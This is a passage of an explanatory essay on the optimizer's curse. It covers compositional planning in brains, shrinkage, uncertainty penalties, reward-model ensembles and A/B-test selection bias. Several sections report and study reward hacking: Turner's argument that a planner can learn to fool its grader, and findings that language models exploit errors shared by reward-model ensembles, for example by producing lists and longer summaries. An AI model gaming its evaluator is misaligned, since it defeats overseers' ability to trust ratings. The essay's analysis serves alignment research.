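"X below" and "Y on top" are each added once and subtracted once, so only "W on top" and "Z below" remain. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the calculated pattern was more like the measured pattern for WZ than the measured pattern for ZW, the same blocks in the opposite order. The front of the hippocampus showed the same effect for silhouettes made from two basic blocks. The brain can therefore represent a new arrangement by adding up patterns for parts in particular positions, but this does not mean that it values the arrangement by adding up the values of its parts.

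Schwartenbeck and colleagues then used magnetic recordings, which track brain activity more quickly, to study how 20 other people worked out each arrangement. They looked for *replay*, in which the brain represents several things in rapid sequence. Every silhouette used three of four blocks, always including one particular block.

For about the first 1.5 seconds, the sequences ran to this fixed block from all the others, including the one missing from the silhouette. Sequences linking the other two blocks in the silhouette appeared at almost the same time. From about 1.6 to 3.5 seconds, sequences to the fixed block came only from blocks in the silhouette. Schwartenbeck and colleagues interpret each sequence as a hypothesis about how the blocks fit together.

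Replay can also represent journeys that an animal has never made. *Reasoning with programs in replay* describes how rodents that have explored two adjoining parts of a maze separately can replay a path through both. In simulations for *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, agents that built maps from familiar pieces behaved optimally in new surroundings without further learning. Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues (2022), in *Replay and compositional computation*, propose that replay can combine any kind of knowledge, a hypothesis they call speculative. For example, someone who knows that a laptop contains a processor, and that the processor draws 30 watts, could work out that the laptop draws at least 30 watts.

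The silhouette experiments can't show whether people exploit errors in their own valuations, because the task involved no valuation. Each puzzle had a correct answer, and the silhouette on the screen showed which arrangements were wrong, whereas a traveller imagining a holiday has nothing similar to check the plan against.

### Byrnes's model

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a model of how brains choose plans and how a brain-like AI might do so. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly inborn reactions, such as those to pain and hunger. In a brain-like AI, programmers would write a learning algorithm like the brain's and a steering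 system to guide what the algorithm learns to pursue.

In this model, the *thought generator* produces one thought at a time, which may be a plan. Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, called *thought assessors*, then estimate its consequences, such as a sweet taste or pain. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with the state of the body into an overall judgment, called *valence*. A thought persists and can lead to action if its valence is high, and gives way to another if its valence is low. So the brain compares plans largely one after another, without listing every possible plan and picking the best.

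Someone walking upstairs to fetch a sweater, for example, is motivated by a learned prediction that it will feel good. Inborn reactions to warmth and touch confirm or correct that prediction only once the sweater is on.

An experiment with rats shows how valence can differ from a stored value. The rats learned that when a lever appeared, unpleasantly salty water would be squirted into their mouths. When the researchers later made them short of salt for the first time, the rats ran to the lever and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salty water. Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, explains this as a learned prediction of salt combined with an inborn craving for it. In a later comment, Byrnes corrected several details of this account and noted that in some other experiments, rats must learn such changes in value from experience. Byrnes presents the wider model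 as personal beliefs, not as the consensus of neuroscientists.

Suppose a family values camping at 3, seeing friends at 3 and live music at 2. They plan a weekend at a festival campsite with friends, which would be worth only 2 because the music would keep everyone awake. The thought assessors respond to the whole thought, so they could predict this if the family had tried to sleep near loud music before. Without such experience, the assessors have to generalise from the parts. If they add the values of the parts, their estimate for the weekend is 8.

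The prediction error is then 2 − 8 = −6. If the assessors spread this evenly over the three parts, each part loses 2 points. The festival now has the right value, but camping, friends and music are all undervalued. An assessor that can also store a value for the combination does better, because further good experiences with each part on its own bring the separate values back up, while further festivals move the combination's value toward the interaction, −6.

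Experience only corrects the values of plans that people carry out. If the family undervalues a canoeing trip and stays at home, they never discover the mistake. For a decision made once, such as moving abroad, the correction comes too late to help.

### Looking for errors or finding them by accident

In Byrnes's model, one part of the brain proposes plans and another judges them, so the first might learn to propose plans that the second misjudges. Byrnes gives the example that people can't salivate heavily just by deciding to, but vividly imagining a salty cracker helps a little. Each time they do this without eating anything salty, the system that controls salivation receives a training signal that helps it avoid repeating the mistake. Byrnes adds that this training may not be enough, because the two parts could settle into a state where conscious imagination still controls salivation.

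Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against building AI systems that search for the plan an evaluator, or *grader*, rates highest. Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school, and compares a son who cares about working hard (*value-child*) with one who cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work (*evaluation-child*).

At first both children study. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he notices flaws in his mother's judgment, such as a crush on the gym teacher that makes her rate time near the teacher too highly. Eventually he might find a bizarre behaviour that she rates at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He would consider this a complete success, but value-child would reject the same plan because it doesn't involve working hard.

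Turner argues that making the grader more intelligent along with the planner would not solve the problem, because a planner that understands the grader can design plans to fool it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a planner of similar intelligence.

Value-child can still make mistakes. One commenter suggested that value-child might read about brain surgery, conclude that it would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make such an error, but said that the child would not be looking for one. Turner also accepts that one of an agent's values can bias its reasoning about what serves another, as when a person who wants a golden laptop reasons that buying it would help the economy.

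An agent's motives determine how it responds to an error it recognises. Suppose one plan is rated 10 but is worth only 1, and the best sound plan is rated 7 and worth 7. Evaluation-child picks the first plan even if he knows the rating is wrong, and loses 6 points of real value. Value-child picks it only if he fails to notice the error. If he notices 80% of such errors, his average loss is 1.2 points.

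The advantage shrinks as the search covers more plans. If value-child considers five such plans and notices each error independently, the chance that he misses at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, so his average loss rises to 4 points. With 20 such plans, the chance is 99%. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate selects for errors whatever the agent's motives, and learned evaluators tend to make their largest errors on unfamiliar plans.

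Turner argues that a sensible agent would not search so widely. Because it can think about its own thinking, it would predict that rating every possible plan leads to a bad choice, and would consider a few promising plans instead. One critic replied that considering only two or three plans does not by itself protect the agent, because the process that produced those plans may already have selected them for the wrong thing.

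The same critic argued that instilling exactly the right values and building a perfect grader are both unrealistic, and that it isn't obvious which approach would work better in practice. Training might produce an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A system meant to make diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers mistakenly rewarded those. It would then pursue the wrong goal without fooling any grader. Another participant accepted that both designs face this training problem, but thought an agent that seeks high ratings has the additional problem that its grader can be fooled.

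Byrnes also replied to Turner, arguing that the objection applies mainly to simple, unchanging graders that must rate an enormous range of plans. An agent with its own idea of a diamond could still find a strange way to satisfy it. The agent would consider this ingenious, while its programmer would consider it a loophole. After their discussion, Turner blamed unclear writing for the apparent disagreement and clarified that the criticism covers only agents whose main or only goal is the rating. It does not cover someone who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun.

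Both sides rely on thought experiments. Turner says that a detailed account of how value-child might think is speculative, and that a first sketch of such an agent in code leaves a lot out.

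## Shrinking estimates and penalising uncertainty

A planner who knows how noisy the estimates are can work out how much of a high estimate to believe. Suppose the true values of comparable options are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each estimate v̂ contains an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. A true value v is more plausible the closer it lies to μ and the closer it lies to v̂. The most plausible v balances the two distances, each divided by its variance:

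(v − μ)/τ² = (v̂ − v)/σ²

Solving for v gives

best guess = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (v̂ − μ)

Given the estimate, the possible true values are also normally distributed, so the most plausible value is their average. Moving an estimate toward the prior mean μ in this way is called *shrinkage*. If μ is 5, τ is 2 and σ is 1, the planner keeps 80% of an estimate's distance from 5, so an estimate of 10 becomes 9. If σ is 4, the planner keeps 20%, and the same estimate becomes 6.

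Smith and Winkler recommend making this adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism", before comparing options. If the prior is right, the adjustment removes the expected disappointment. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the planner knows only the estimates. The adjusted estimate is right on average given the original estimates, and because the choice depends only on those, it is still right on average for the chosen option.

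The web essay *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that choices based on shrunken estimates are also at least as good on average as those based on the raw estimates, because the planner picks the option with the highest expected value given the data. If a plan's value is the sum of its parts' values, its expected value is the sum of their expected values, so the planner can still fill each slot separately.

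Picking the highest adjusted estimate doesn't bring back the optimizer's curse if the prior is right, because the adjustment already accounts for the error in every estimate, including the highest. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, since the adjusted figures are just new estimates.

### When shrinkage changes the plan

Shrinkage can change the choice within a slot if some estimates are noisier than others, as in the earlier comparison of a well-known option and a new one, or if the prior means differ. Otherwise it changes only the forecast. Suppose τ equals σ, so the planner moves each estimate halfway to its prior mean. A restaurant with an estimate of 8, on a street where restaurants average 3, has a best guess of 5.5. One with an estimate of 7, on a street where they average 6, has a best guess of 6.5 and is the better choice.

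Shrinkage also helps when a plan can have any number of parts. In the earlier example with 100 optional parts, each truly worth −0.5σ, the planner lost 15.4σ by adding the 31 parts with positive estimates. With the right prior (μ = −0.5σ and τ = 0), the best guess for every part is −0.5σ, so the planner adds none.

If the true values instead vary around −0.5σ with a standard deviation of σ, the best guess is v̂/2 − 0.25σ. This is positive only when the estimate exceeds 0.5σ, the threshold that raised the plan's true value from 8.4σ to 10.0σ. The sum of the best guesses also averages 10.0σ, matching the plan's true value, whereas the raw estimates for the worse plan summed to 34.9σ.

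### Finding the prior

A planner who doesn't know μ and τ can sometimes infer them from the estimates. Another reader of the same essay gave an example with ten labelled boxes of gold coins. One label is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine labels shows the number of coins in the box plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. They read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins.

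The variance of the nine labels is 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5.0 for real differences between the boxes. The planner should therefore keep 5.0/71.5 = 7% of each label's distance from the average label, 48.6. The estimate for the box marked 60 is then 49.4 coins, so the box with exactly 50 coins is the better choice. That estimate is still too high, because the errors on these nine labels happened to average +3.6.

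As a compromise, Smith and Winkler suggest shrinking toward a weighted average of the planner's own prior mean and the mean of the estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, partly to limit the damage from a wrong prior.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people's priors are usually too wide, so some of the curse remains after shrinkage. Suppose τ equals σ but the planner thinks τ is 2σ, and so keeps 80% of each estimate's distance from the prior mean instead of 50%. With ten slots and ten options in each, the chosen plan is then overvalued by 6.5σ, compared with 10.9σ without shrinkage.

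A prior with the wrong mean can leave a bad plan unchanged. If the planner with 100 harmful parts assumes that their values average zero and that τ equals σ, shrinkage halves every estimate without changing its sign. The planner still includes 31 parts and loses 15.4σ, although the forecast falls from +19.8σ to +9.9σ.

### Penalising each part or the whole plan

An *uncertainty penalty* is an amount subtracted from an estimate in proportion to the estimate's uncertainty. The planner chooses a multiplier β and can penalise either each part or the total. Subtracting βσ from each part lowers the total for a plan with k parts by βkσ. The planner can instead add up the parts and subtract β times the standard deviation of the total error. The table uses the earlier formula for that standard deviation, with β = 1 and correlation ρ between the errors of any two parts.

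| Parts | Penalty on each part | Penalty on the plan, ρ = 0 | Penalty on the plan, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ | 1σ | 1σ |
| 10 | 10σ | 3.16σ | 6.08σ |
| 30 | 30σ | 5.5σ | 17.1σ |
| 100 | 100σ | 10σ | 55.4σ |

The two penalties are equal only if the errors in a plan are perfectly correlated. If the errors are independent, penalising each part of a k-part plan subtracts √k times as much, which heavily disfavours long plans. Suppose a planner is offered 30 optional parts, each with an estimate of +0.8σ. Penalising each part by σ leaves it at −0.2σ, so the planner rejects them all. Penalising the whole plan by its standard deviation, √30σ ≈ 5.5σ, leaves 24σ − 5.5σ = 18.5σ. If the errors are independent and the parts were not picked from a longer list, the plan's true value would be negative only if its total error exceeded four standard deviations.

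Neither penalty measures how much a search inflates the forecast. When a planner fills each of ten slots with the best-looking of ten equally good options, the forecast total is 15.4σ too high. With β = 1, it is still 12.2σ too high after the plan penalty and 5.4σ too high after the separate penalties. Shrinkage with the right prior removes all 15.4σ.

Separate penalties do keep the search easy, since the planner can still pick the option with the highest penalised estimate in each slot. A penalty on the whole plan makes the slots depend on each other. Suppose each of ten slots has a safe option worth exactly 1.0 and a risky one with an estimate of 1.6 and an independent error with standard deviation 1. If the penalty is one standard deviation of the plan's total error (β = 1), ten safe options score 10, and one risky option with nine safe ones scores 10.6 − 1 = 9.6. A planner who starts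 with ten safe options and changes one slot at a time will therefore keep them all, even though ten risky options score 16 − 3.16 = 12.8.

Degenne and Perchet describe the same trade-off for algorithms that add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. Giving each part its own bonus allows a fast search. A single bonus for the whole plan adapts to the correlations between parts but makes the search slower.

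Penalising the variance instead of the standard deviation avoids this problem when errors are independent, because the variances of independent errors add up. Subtracting half the variance gives each risky option 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the planner can choose it in every slot without considering the other slots. The ten separate penalties then add up to the penalty on the whole plan. But if the errors are positively correlated, the separate penalties are too small.

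### An honest forecast or protection

Shrinkage is meant to give the right expected value, while a penalty is meant to lower the estimate below it. Suppose option A is worth exactly 1.0, and option B's estimated value after shrinkage is 1.3, with a standard deviation of 1. A planner who wants the highest average result picks B. A penalty with β = 1 lowers B to 0.3, so the planner picks A. The planner then avoids a 38% chance of doing worse than A, but gives up 0.3 points per choice on average, or about 300 points over a thousand such choices.

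That drawback may be acceptable if a bad result would be disastrous, or if nobody knows a reasonable prior. A penalty is harder to justify when the planner can learn from results, because it discourages trying uncertain options that might turn out to be good. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study a program that starts with past records and then learns from its own choices. They find that subtracting a penalty suits a short period of use, while adding a bonus is preferable over a longer one.

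### Cautious choice from fixed records

Some planners can't test their options before choosing. A hospital, for example, may have records of past treatments but no right to experiment on patients. For such cases, the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends choosing the option with the highest *lower confidence bound*, a number that the option's true value very probably exceeds. The bound is the option's average recorded result minus a penalty, which is larger for options with fewer records because their averages are less reliable.

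Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits*, apply this to plans. If each part's outcomes lie between 0 and 1, their program subtracts

√(log(4mn/δ) / 2N)

from the part's average, where m is here the total number of parts, n the number of records, N the number of records that include the part, and δ a small allowed chance of failure. With 100 parts, 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, a part that averages 0.95 over ten records falls to 0.06. A part that averages 0.70 over 100 records falls only to 0.42. The program then searches for the best plan using these lower figures.

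To see why such caution limits the loss, let V be a plan's true value and L its total after the penalties. Let c be the plan with the highest L and b the plan with the highest V, and assume that each part's average is off by at most its penalty.

- V(c) ≥ L(c), because the penalties cover the errors.
- L(c) ≥ L(b), because c has the highest L.
- L(b) ≥ V(b) minus twice the penalties on b's parts, because b may be undervalued by the full penalty before the planner subtracts it.

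The loss is therefore at most twice the total penalty on the parts of the best plan. The earlier guarantee of 2ε needed an accurate estimate for every plan, but this one needs good data only on the parts of the best plan. The penalties keep poorly measured plans from being chosen just because their estimates happen to be too high. The records need not include the best plan itself, as long as its parts appear often enough.

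Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their proof uses separate routes on which all the road segments turn out well or badly together. The errors within a plan are then perfectly correlated, so penalising each part is no harsher than penalising the plan as a whole.

In simulations, a program recommended lists of products to users who bought at most one. The cautious method's shortfall from the best list was 20% smaller than that of a method using plain averages, and 48% smaller than that of a method that added a bonus for uncertainty. In a test that stored a language model's answers for reuse, the cautious method's costs were up to 36% lower than those of one existing method and up to 21% lower than those of another.

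### Ensembles of value estimates

Counting records doesn't work well for a neural network, because its estimate for one case also draws on similar cases. Researchers often use an *ensemble* instead, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. Their estimates tend to differ on unfamiliar cases, as with the 100 protein networks described earlier, so the standard deviation of the estimates serves as a measure of uncertainty.

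Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that how a program applies this penalty can matter a great deal. In reinforcement learning, a network learns the value of an action as the immediate reward plus its own estimate of what follows. In one design, several networks learn independently and the program subtracts the standard deviation of their final estimates, which corresponds to penalising the whole plan. In the more common design, all the networks learn from one shared target that already includes a penalty for the next step, so the penalties add up from step to step, like penalties on separate parts.

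The shared version can turn a penalty into a bonus. A network estimates the value of unfamiliar situations by extrapolating from familiar ones, and extrapolation can give some familiar situations negative weight. For example, on a straight line, the value at position 2 is twice the value at position 1 minus the value at position 0. If the penalties at positions 1 and 0 are 1 and 3, the penalty at position 2 is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, which raises the estimate. By contrast, the final standard deviation of independent networks can't be negative.

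Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small simulations and excluded those in which learning could diverge. In 221 simulations, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one action. They then tested both designs in mazes where a simulated four-legged robot, trained only on recordings of other journeys, had to reach the opposite corner. The table shows average scores for independent networks on the medium and large mazes, with two sets of recordings for each.

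| Maze and recordings | Best earlier method compared | 4 independent networks | 64 independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first set | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, second set | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, first set | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, second set | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

With shared targets, the program failed completely on the maze tasks, although the code differed by only two lines. Ghasemipour and colleagues picked the best settings for each maze after seeing the results, which may have slightly inflated the scores in the table. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points on the large mazes.

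Training 64 independent networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ensembles whose members share most of one network need less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes. On simpler walking tasks, 64 networks did no better than four. An ensemble was not enough when the recordings contained only expert behaviour, because the networks had no examples of bad actions to learn from. The program then also had to lower the values of actions that were absent from the data.

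Newer methods still use both kinds of penalty. *UNIQ* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from the target for each step. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains ten models of the environment and relies on a pessimistic subset of five. Its value estimates stayed close to the true return and consistently below it, as cautious estimates should. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited evaluator errors more when they later learned from new experience.

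### Ensembles of reward models

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether ensembles of reward models protect language models from overoptimization. They trained five networks from scratch on general text, then trained each five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test cases, but when two models built on different networks scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

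Summaries selected by an ensemble of five reward models built on different networks beat the language model's ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models built on the same network and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences scored these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model that had not been given the preference data also rated the ensembles above single reward models.

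Most of the benefit came from averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean made little further difference, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

The ensembles didn't stop a language model from exploiting errors that all five reward models shared. After reinforcement learning, the share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from the training data.

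In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an essay 8 points, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and every judge scored it 3 points too high.

If the errors of J judges have the same standard deviation and an average correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from J/(1 + (J−1)ρ) independent judges with that standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5, the average from five judges is as accurate as that from 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred judges are equivalent to only 1.98.

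When judges share errors, they can disagree less even as their average becomes less accurate. Suppose five judges each have an error variance of σ². If their errors are independent, the mean squared difference between their scores and the average is 0.8σ², and the average has an error variance of 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the disagreement drops to 0.16σ² while the error variance of the average rises to 0.84σ². A penalty based on disagreement would therefore be smaller even though the average is less reliable. Checking the judges against one stronger judge doesn't fully solve this, because the stronger judge's random errors can't be distinguished from errors the others share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks of different kinds, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

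Small ensembles also measure disagreement badly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that with five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. They derive the common ensemble rules from one formula,

cautious score = −t × log(average of e^(−score/t))

where a smaller t means more caution. As t grows, the result approaches the average score, and as t approaches zero, it approaches the lowest. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2t.

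That last version can be badly wrong when the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose eight members give an answer 9 points and two give it 1 point. With t = 0.5, the full formula gives 1.8, but subtracting the variance gives −4.0, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues add that the penalty is useful only if the measured uncertainty matches how wrong the reward model is.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

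Another approach is to penalise unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal signals on a language model's ordinary answers. The small network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the program subtracts these errors from the reward model's scores. The table shows accuracy when the program chose among 512 answers, using a small network trained only on school mathematics.

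| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers and then declined, so the penalty prevented most of the damage from a larger search. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer (last column) worked better than the combination in two of the three tests. The reward model was weak, from the same family as the one that lowered accuracy in the earlier test with 8,192 answers. Much of the improvement came from relying on it less.

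### Errors that both methods miss

Shrinkage and penalties depend on a description of the errors, which may be wrong. In the earlier example with rare slips, one estimate in a hundred was too high by a random amount in the hundreds. The shrinkage formula for normal errors multiplies every estimate's distance from the mean by the same factor, so the option with the slip still ranks first. A planner who knew about the slips would conclude that an estimate of 300 was almost certainly a mistake and that the option's value was probably close to the average.

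Missing interactions are harder to correct. On the day trip, more reviews of the restaurant and the hill walk would bring both the shrinkage and the penalty toward zero, but the 3-point error from their interaction would remain. An ensemble of additive models would not help either, since every member leaves out the same interaction and all of them could predict the same wrong total.

The traveller can correct part of this error using records of complete plans. If past day trips were worth 2 points less on average than their additive estimates, the traveller can subtract 2 points from the next estimate. But this correction is the same for every three-part plan, so it doesn't account for the restaurant going badly with the hill walk and well with the swim.

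## Product changes tested separately and launched together

Companies that run websites and apps usually test a change before they release it to everyone. In an *A/B test*, they show the new version to one randomly chosen group of users and the current version to another, then compare the groups on a measure such as sales or hours watched. They launch the changes that do well. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper from Amazon, Kessler (2024) writes that many companies then add up the measured gains from each team's launches and use the totals to decide where to spend money.

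The launched changes form a composite plan, and the plan's additive estimate is the sum of their measured gains. Each change is an optional part that the company includes only if its measured gain is high enough.

### Selection bias in one test

Write Δ for a change's true gain, s for the standard error of its test (the standard deviation of the estimation error) and c for the lowest measured gain at which the company launches. The change passes if the error exceeds c − Δ, which is z = (c − Δ)/s standard errors. For normal errors, the average of all standard normal draws above z is

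∫ x φ(x) dx / (1 − Φ(z)), with the integral running from z upward

The slope of φ at x is −xφ(x), so the integral equals φ(z). Among launched changes, therefore,

average overestimate = s · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Suppose each change has a true gain of 5, the standard error is 3, and the company launches only changes with a measured gain above 6, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Then z is 1/3, φ(z) is 0.377 and 1 − Φ(z) is 0.369. The average overestimate is 3 × 1.02 = 3.06, so the launched changes have an average measured gain of 8.06. Ten such launches appear to be worth 80.6 in total, which is 30.6 more than their true value of 50.

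Each of these launches was a real improvement. The company would have to test about 27 such changes to get ten launches, and it would reject 17 that were just as good. The usual 95% margin of error for the sum of ten tests is ±18.6, which gives a range from 62 to 99 and is again too small.

| True gain | Chance of launch | Average measured gain if launched | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
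| 2 | 9% | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 37% | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 91% | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The first three rows have almost the same average measured gain, so a measured gain of 7 or 8 is poor evidence of which launches were worthwhile.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, found this bias in real tests. They randomly split the users in each of 1,026 tests from one product team into two halves. They used only the first half to select the 168 tests whose results had less than a 10% chance of occurring if the change did nothing. About 103 tests would pass this filter even if no change had any effect. The selected tests generally showed smaller effects in the second half. The shortfall was larger in tests with fewer than 20 million users, and it almost disappeared for the largest effects. Both halves tested the same change at the same time, so neither interactions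 nor fading novelty can explain the difference.

### Measuring the whole set with a holdout

*Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes a *holdout*, a group of randomly chosen users who never receive the new features. Comparing this group with everyone else measures the combined effect of all the launched changes. Product teams almost always keep holdouts for this purpose, according to *Accountability Infrastructure* (2023).

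The holdout's result can differ from the sum of the separate gains for several reasons. One is that the holdout's data weren't used to select the changes, so the lucky errors that got them launched don't carry over. In the example, the holdout's result would average 50 instead of 80.6. Another is that the holdout comparison includes every interaction between the launched changes.

Gains can also change after the test ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a *novelty effect*, in which users respond strongly to a feature because it is new, and a *primacy effect*, in which the benefit grows as users get used to the feature. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) adds seasonal changes and *pull-forward* effects, such as when a discount leads people to buy now what they would have bought next month. If a quarter of every true gain in the example faded, the holdout would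 measure 37.5 on average.

In products that connect people, the holdout itself can lower the gain. If a feature works only when both people have it and 10% of users are in the holdout, everyone else can use it with about 90% of their contacts.

Finally, the holdout's result is noisy. A holdout as large as one test group, compared with an equally large group of other users, would measure the total with a standard error of 3, the same as for a single test. But companies want few users to miss out on improvements, so they prefer smaller holdouts. With a holdout a tenth of that size, the standard error is about 6.7 even if the comparison group is very large, and with one a hundredth of the size, it is about 21. The smallest of these holdouts could not reliably distinguish a total of 50 from one of 80.6.

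A holdout gives one number for the whole set of changes, so it can't separate these causes. If the holdout with a standard error of 6.7 measured 45, selection and noise would be enough to explain the gap from 80.6. If it measured 20, another cause would probably be involved, but the company would not know whether the changes clashed or their novelty wore off. *Evaluating for the long term* calls long-running holdouts the gold standard for long-term effects, but notes that companies often keep adding changes to the treated group. It leaves open how to isolate the lasting effect of each change.

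### How often changes interact

Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023), by Monwhea Jeng, reports a search for interactions between tests in four major products. Each product runs hundreds of tests a day on millions of users, and a user can be in several at once. For each product, the analysis took every pair of tests running on one day and checked, for every metric, whether the effect of one change depended on which version of the other a user had.

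This produced hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so some were bound to look significant by chance. After correcting for this, the analysis detected no interactions in three products. In the fourth, it detected an interaction in about one in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric. No change in these cases had a significant benefit with one version of the other change and significant harm with the other version.

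Severe clashes are still possible. Jeng gives the example of one test that turns an advertisement's text red and another that turns its background red. Microsoft separates tests it expects to clash like this, although the product group in this study did not.

The study is good evidence that interactions rarely change a decision about a single feature, but weaker evidence about the sum of many gains. Jeng acknowledges that the analysis could have missed small interactions, such as a change that gains 10% with one version of another change and 11% with the other. In the worked example, if two tests with standard errors of 3 run on the same users, the estimate of their interaction has a standard error of 6, so an interaction of −0.1 would be undetectable. If every pair interacted that much, ten launches would lose 4.5 of 50 points, but a hundred launches would lose 495 of 500.

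The sum also includes some interactions. If a company launches one change before it tests the next, the second test measures the gain on top of the first. Tests that overlap also capture part of the interaction. Suppose two changes are worth 5 each alone but only 8 together, an interaction of −2. If both tests run at once and each gives its change to a random half of all users, each measured gain includes half of the interaction. Each test then measures 4 on average, and the sum is the correct 8. If each test gives its change to only 5% of users, each measures 4.9 on average, and the sum of 9.8 is too high. These figures don't include any selection bias.

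Interactions can be large when two changes affect the same page. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes two overlapping tests at LinkedIn on a page that leads to subscriptions, one of new wording and one of a new layout. The analysis grouped several million users by which tests they had encountered and which versions they had seen.

| Version of the page | Estimated increase in conversion rate |
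|---|---|
| Best wording, analysed without regard to the other test | 36.9% |
| Best layout, analysed without regard to the other test | 26.2% |
| Best wording with the old layout | 62.3% |
| Best layout with the old wording | 48.6% |
| Both together | 96.0% |

The first two figures add up to 63.1%, which is too low, and the next two to 110.9%, which is too high. Percentages with different baselines need not add up exactly, but Hosseini reports that the absolute differences did not add up either. The 96.0% is also the highest of 14 combinations, so selection may have inflated it somewhat.

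This example shows that strong interactions exist, but not that they are common. Hosseini agrees that most interactions are small and recommends the method only for selected sets of tests. However, an Amazon Music paper, *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Stein and colleagues, 2022), warns that simultaneous tests can interact and reduce users' overall engagement. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) states that interactions can be common even when companies expect them to be weak. Microsoft's count is the most direct evidence of how often interactions occur, and it suggests that selection usually accounts for more of the gap than clashes between individual pairs do.

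### Correcting the sum

*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018), a paper from Airbnb, introduced the first correction designed for such totals. A test adds to the error in the total only if the company launches the change. Multiplying the average overestimate by the chance of launch, 1 − Φ(z), gives an expected error of s·φ(z) per test. In the example this is 1.13, and 27 tests add up to the same excess of about 30.6.

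The company doesn't know the true gains, so it must calculate z from the measured ones. According to Deng and colleagues, Lee and Shen do this once and don't repeat the calculation with the corrected gains. In the example, their correction would remove about 22 of the 30.6 points on average. It also applies only to the total for a group of tests, because it averages over launched and rejected changes. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog doubted that the correction was very effective. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, Gelman instead recommended a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and shrinks the noisy ones.

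Kessler's correction at Amazon shrinks the measured gains, using a prior estimated from the tests themselves, and then adds up the shrunken gains of the launched changes. For Amazon's 2023 tests, the corrected total was 41% of the uncorrected sum. The correction also changed how credit was divided among 12 product groups. One group's share of the total rose by about 40%, and another's fell by about half.

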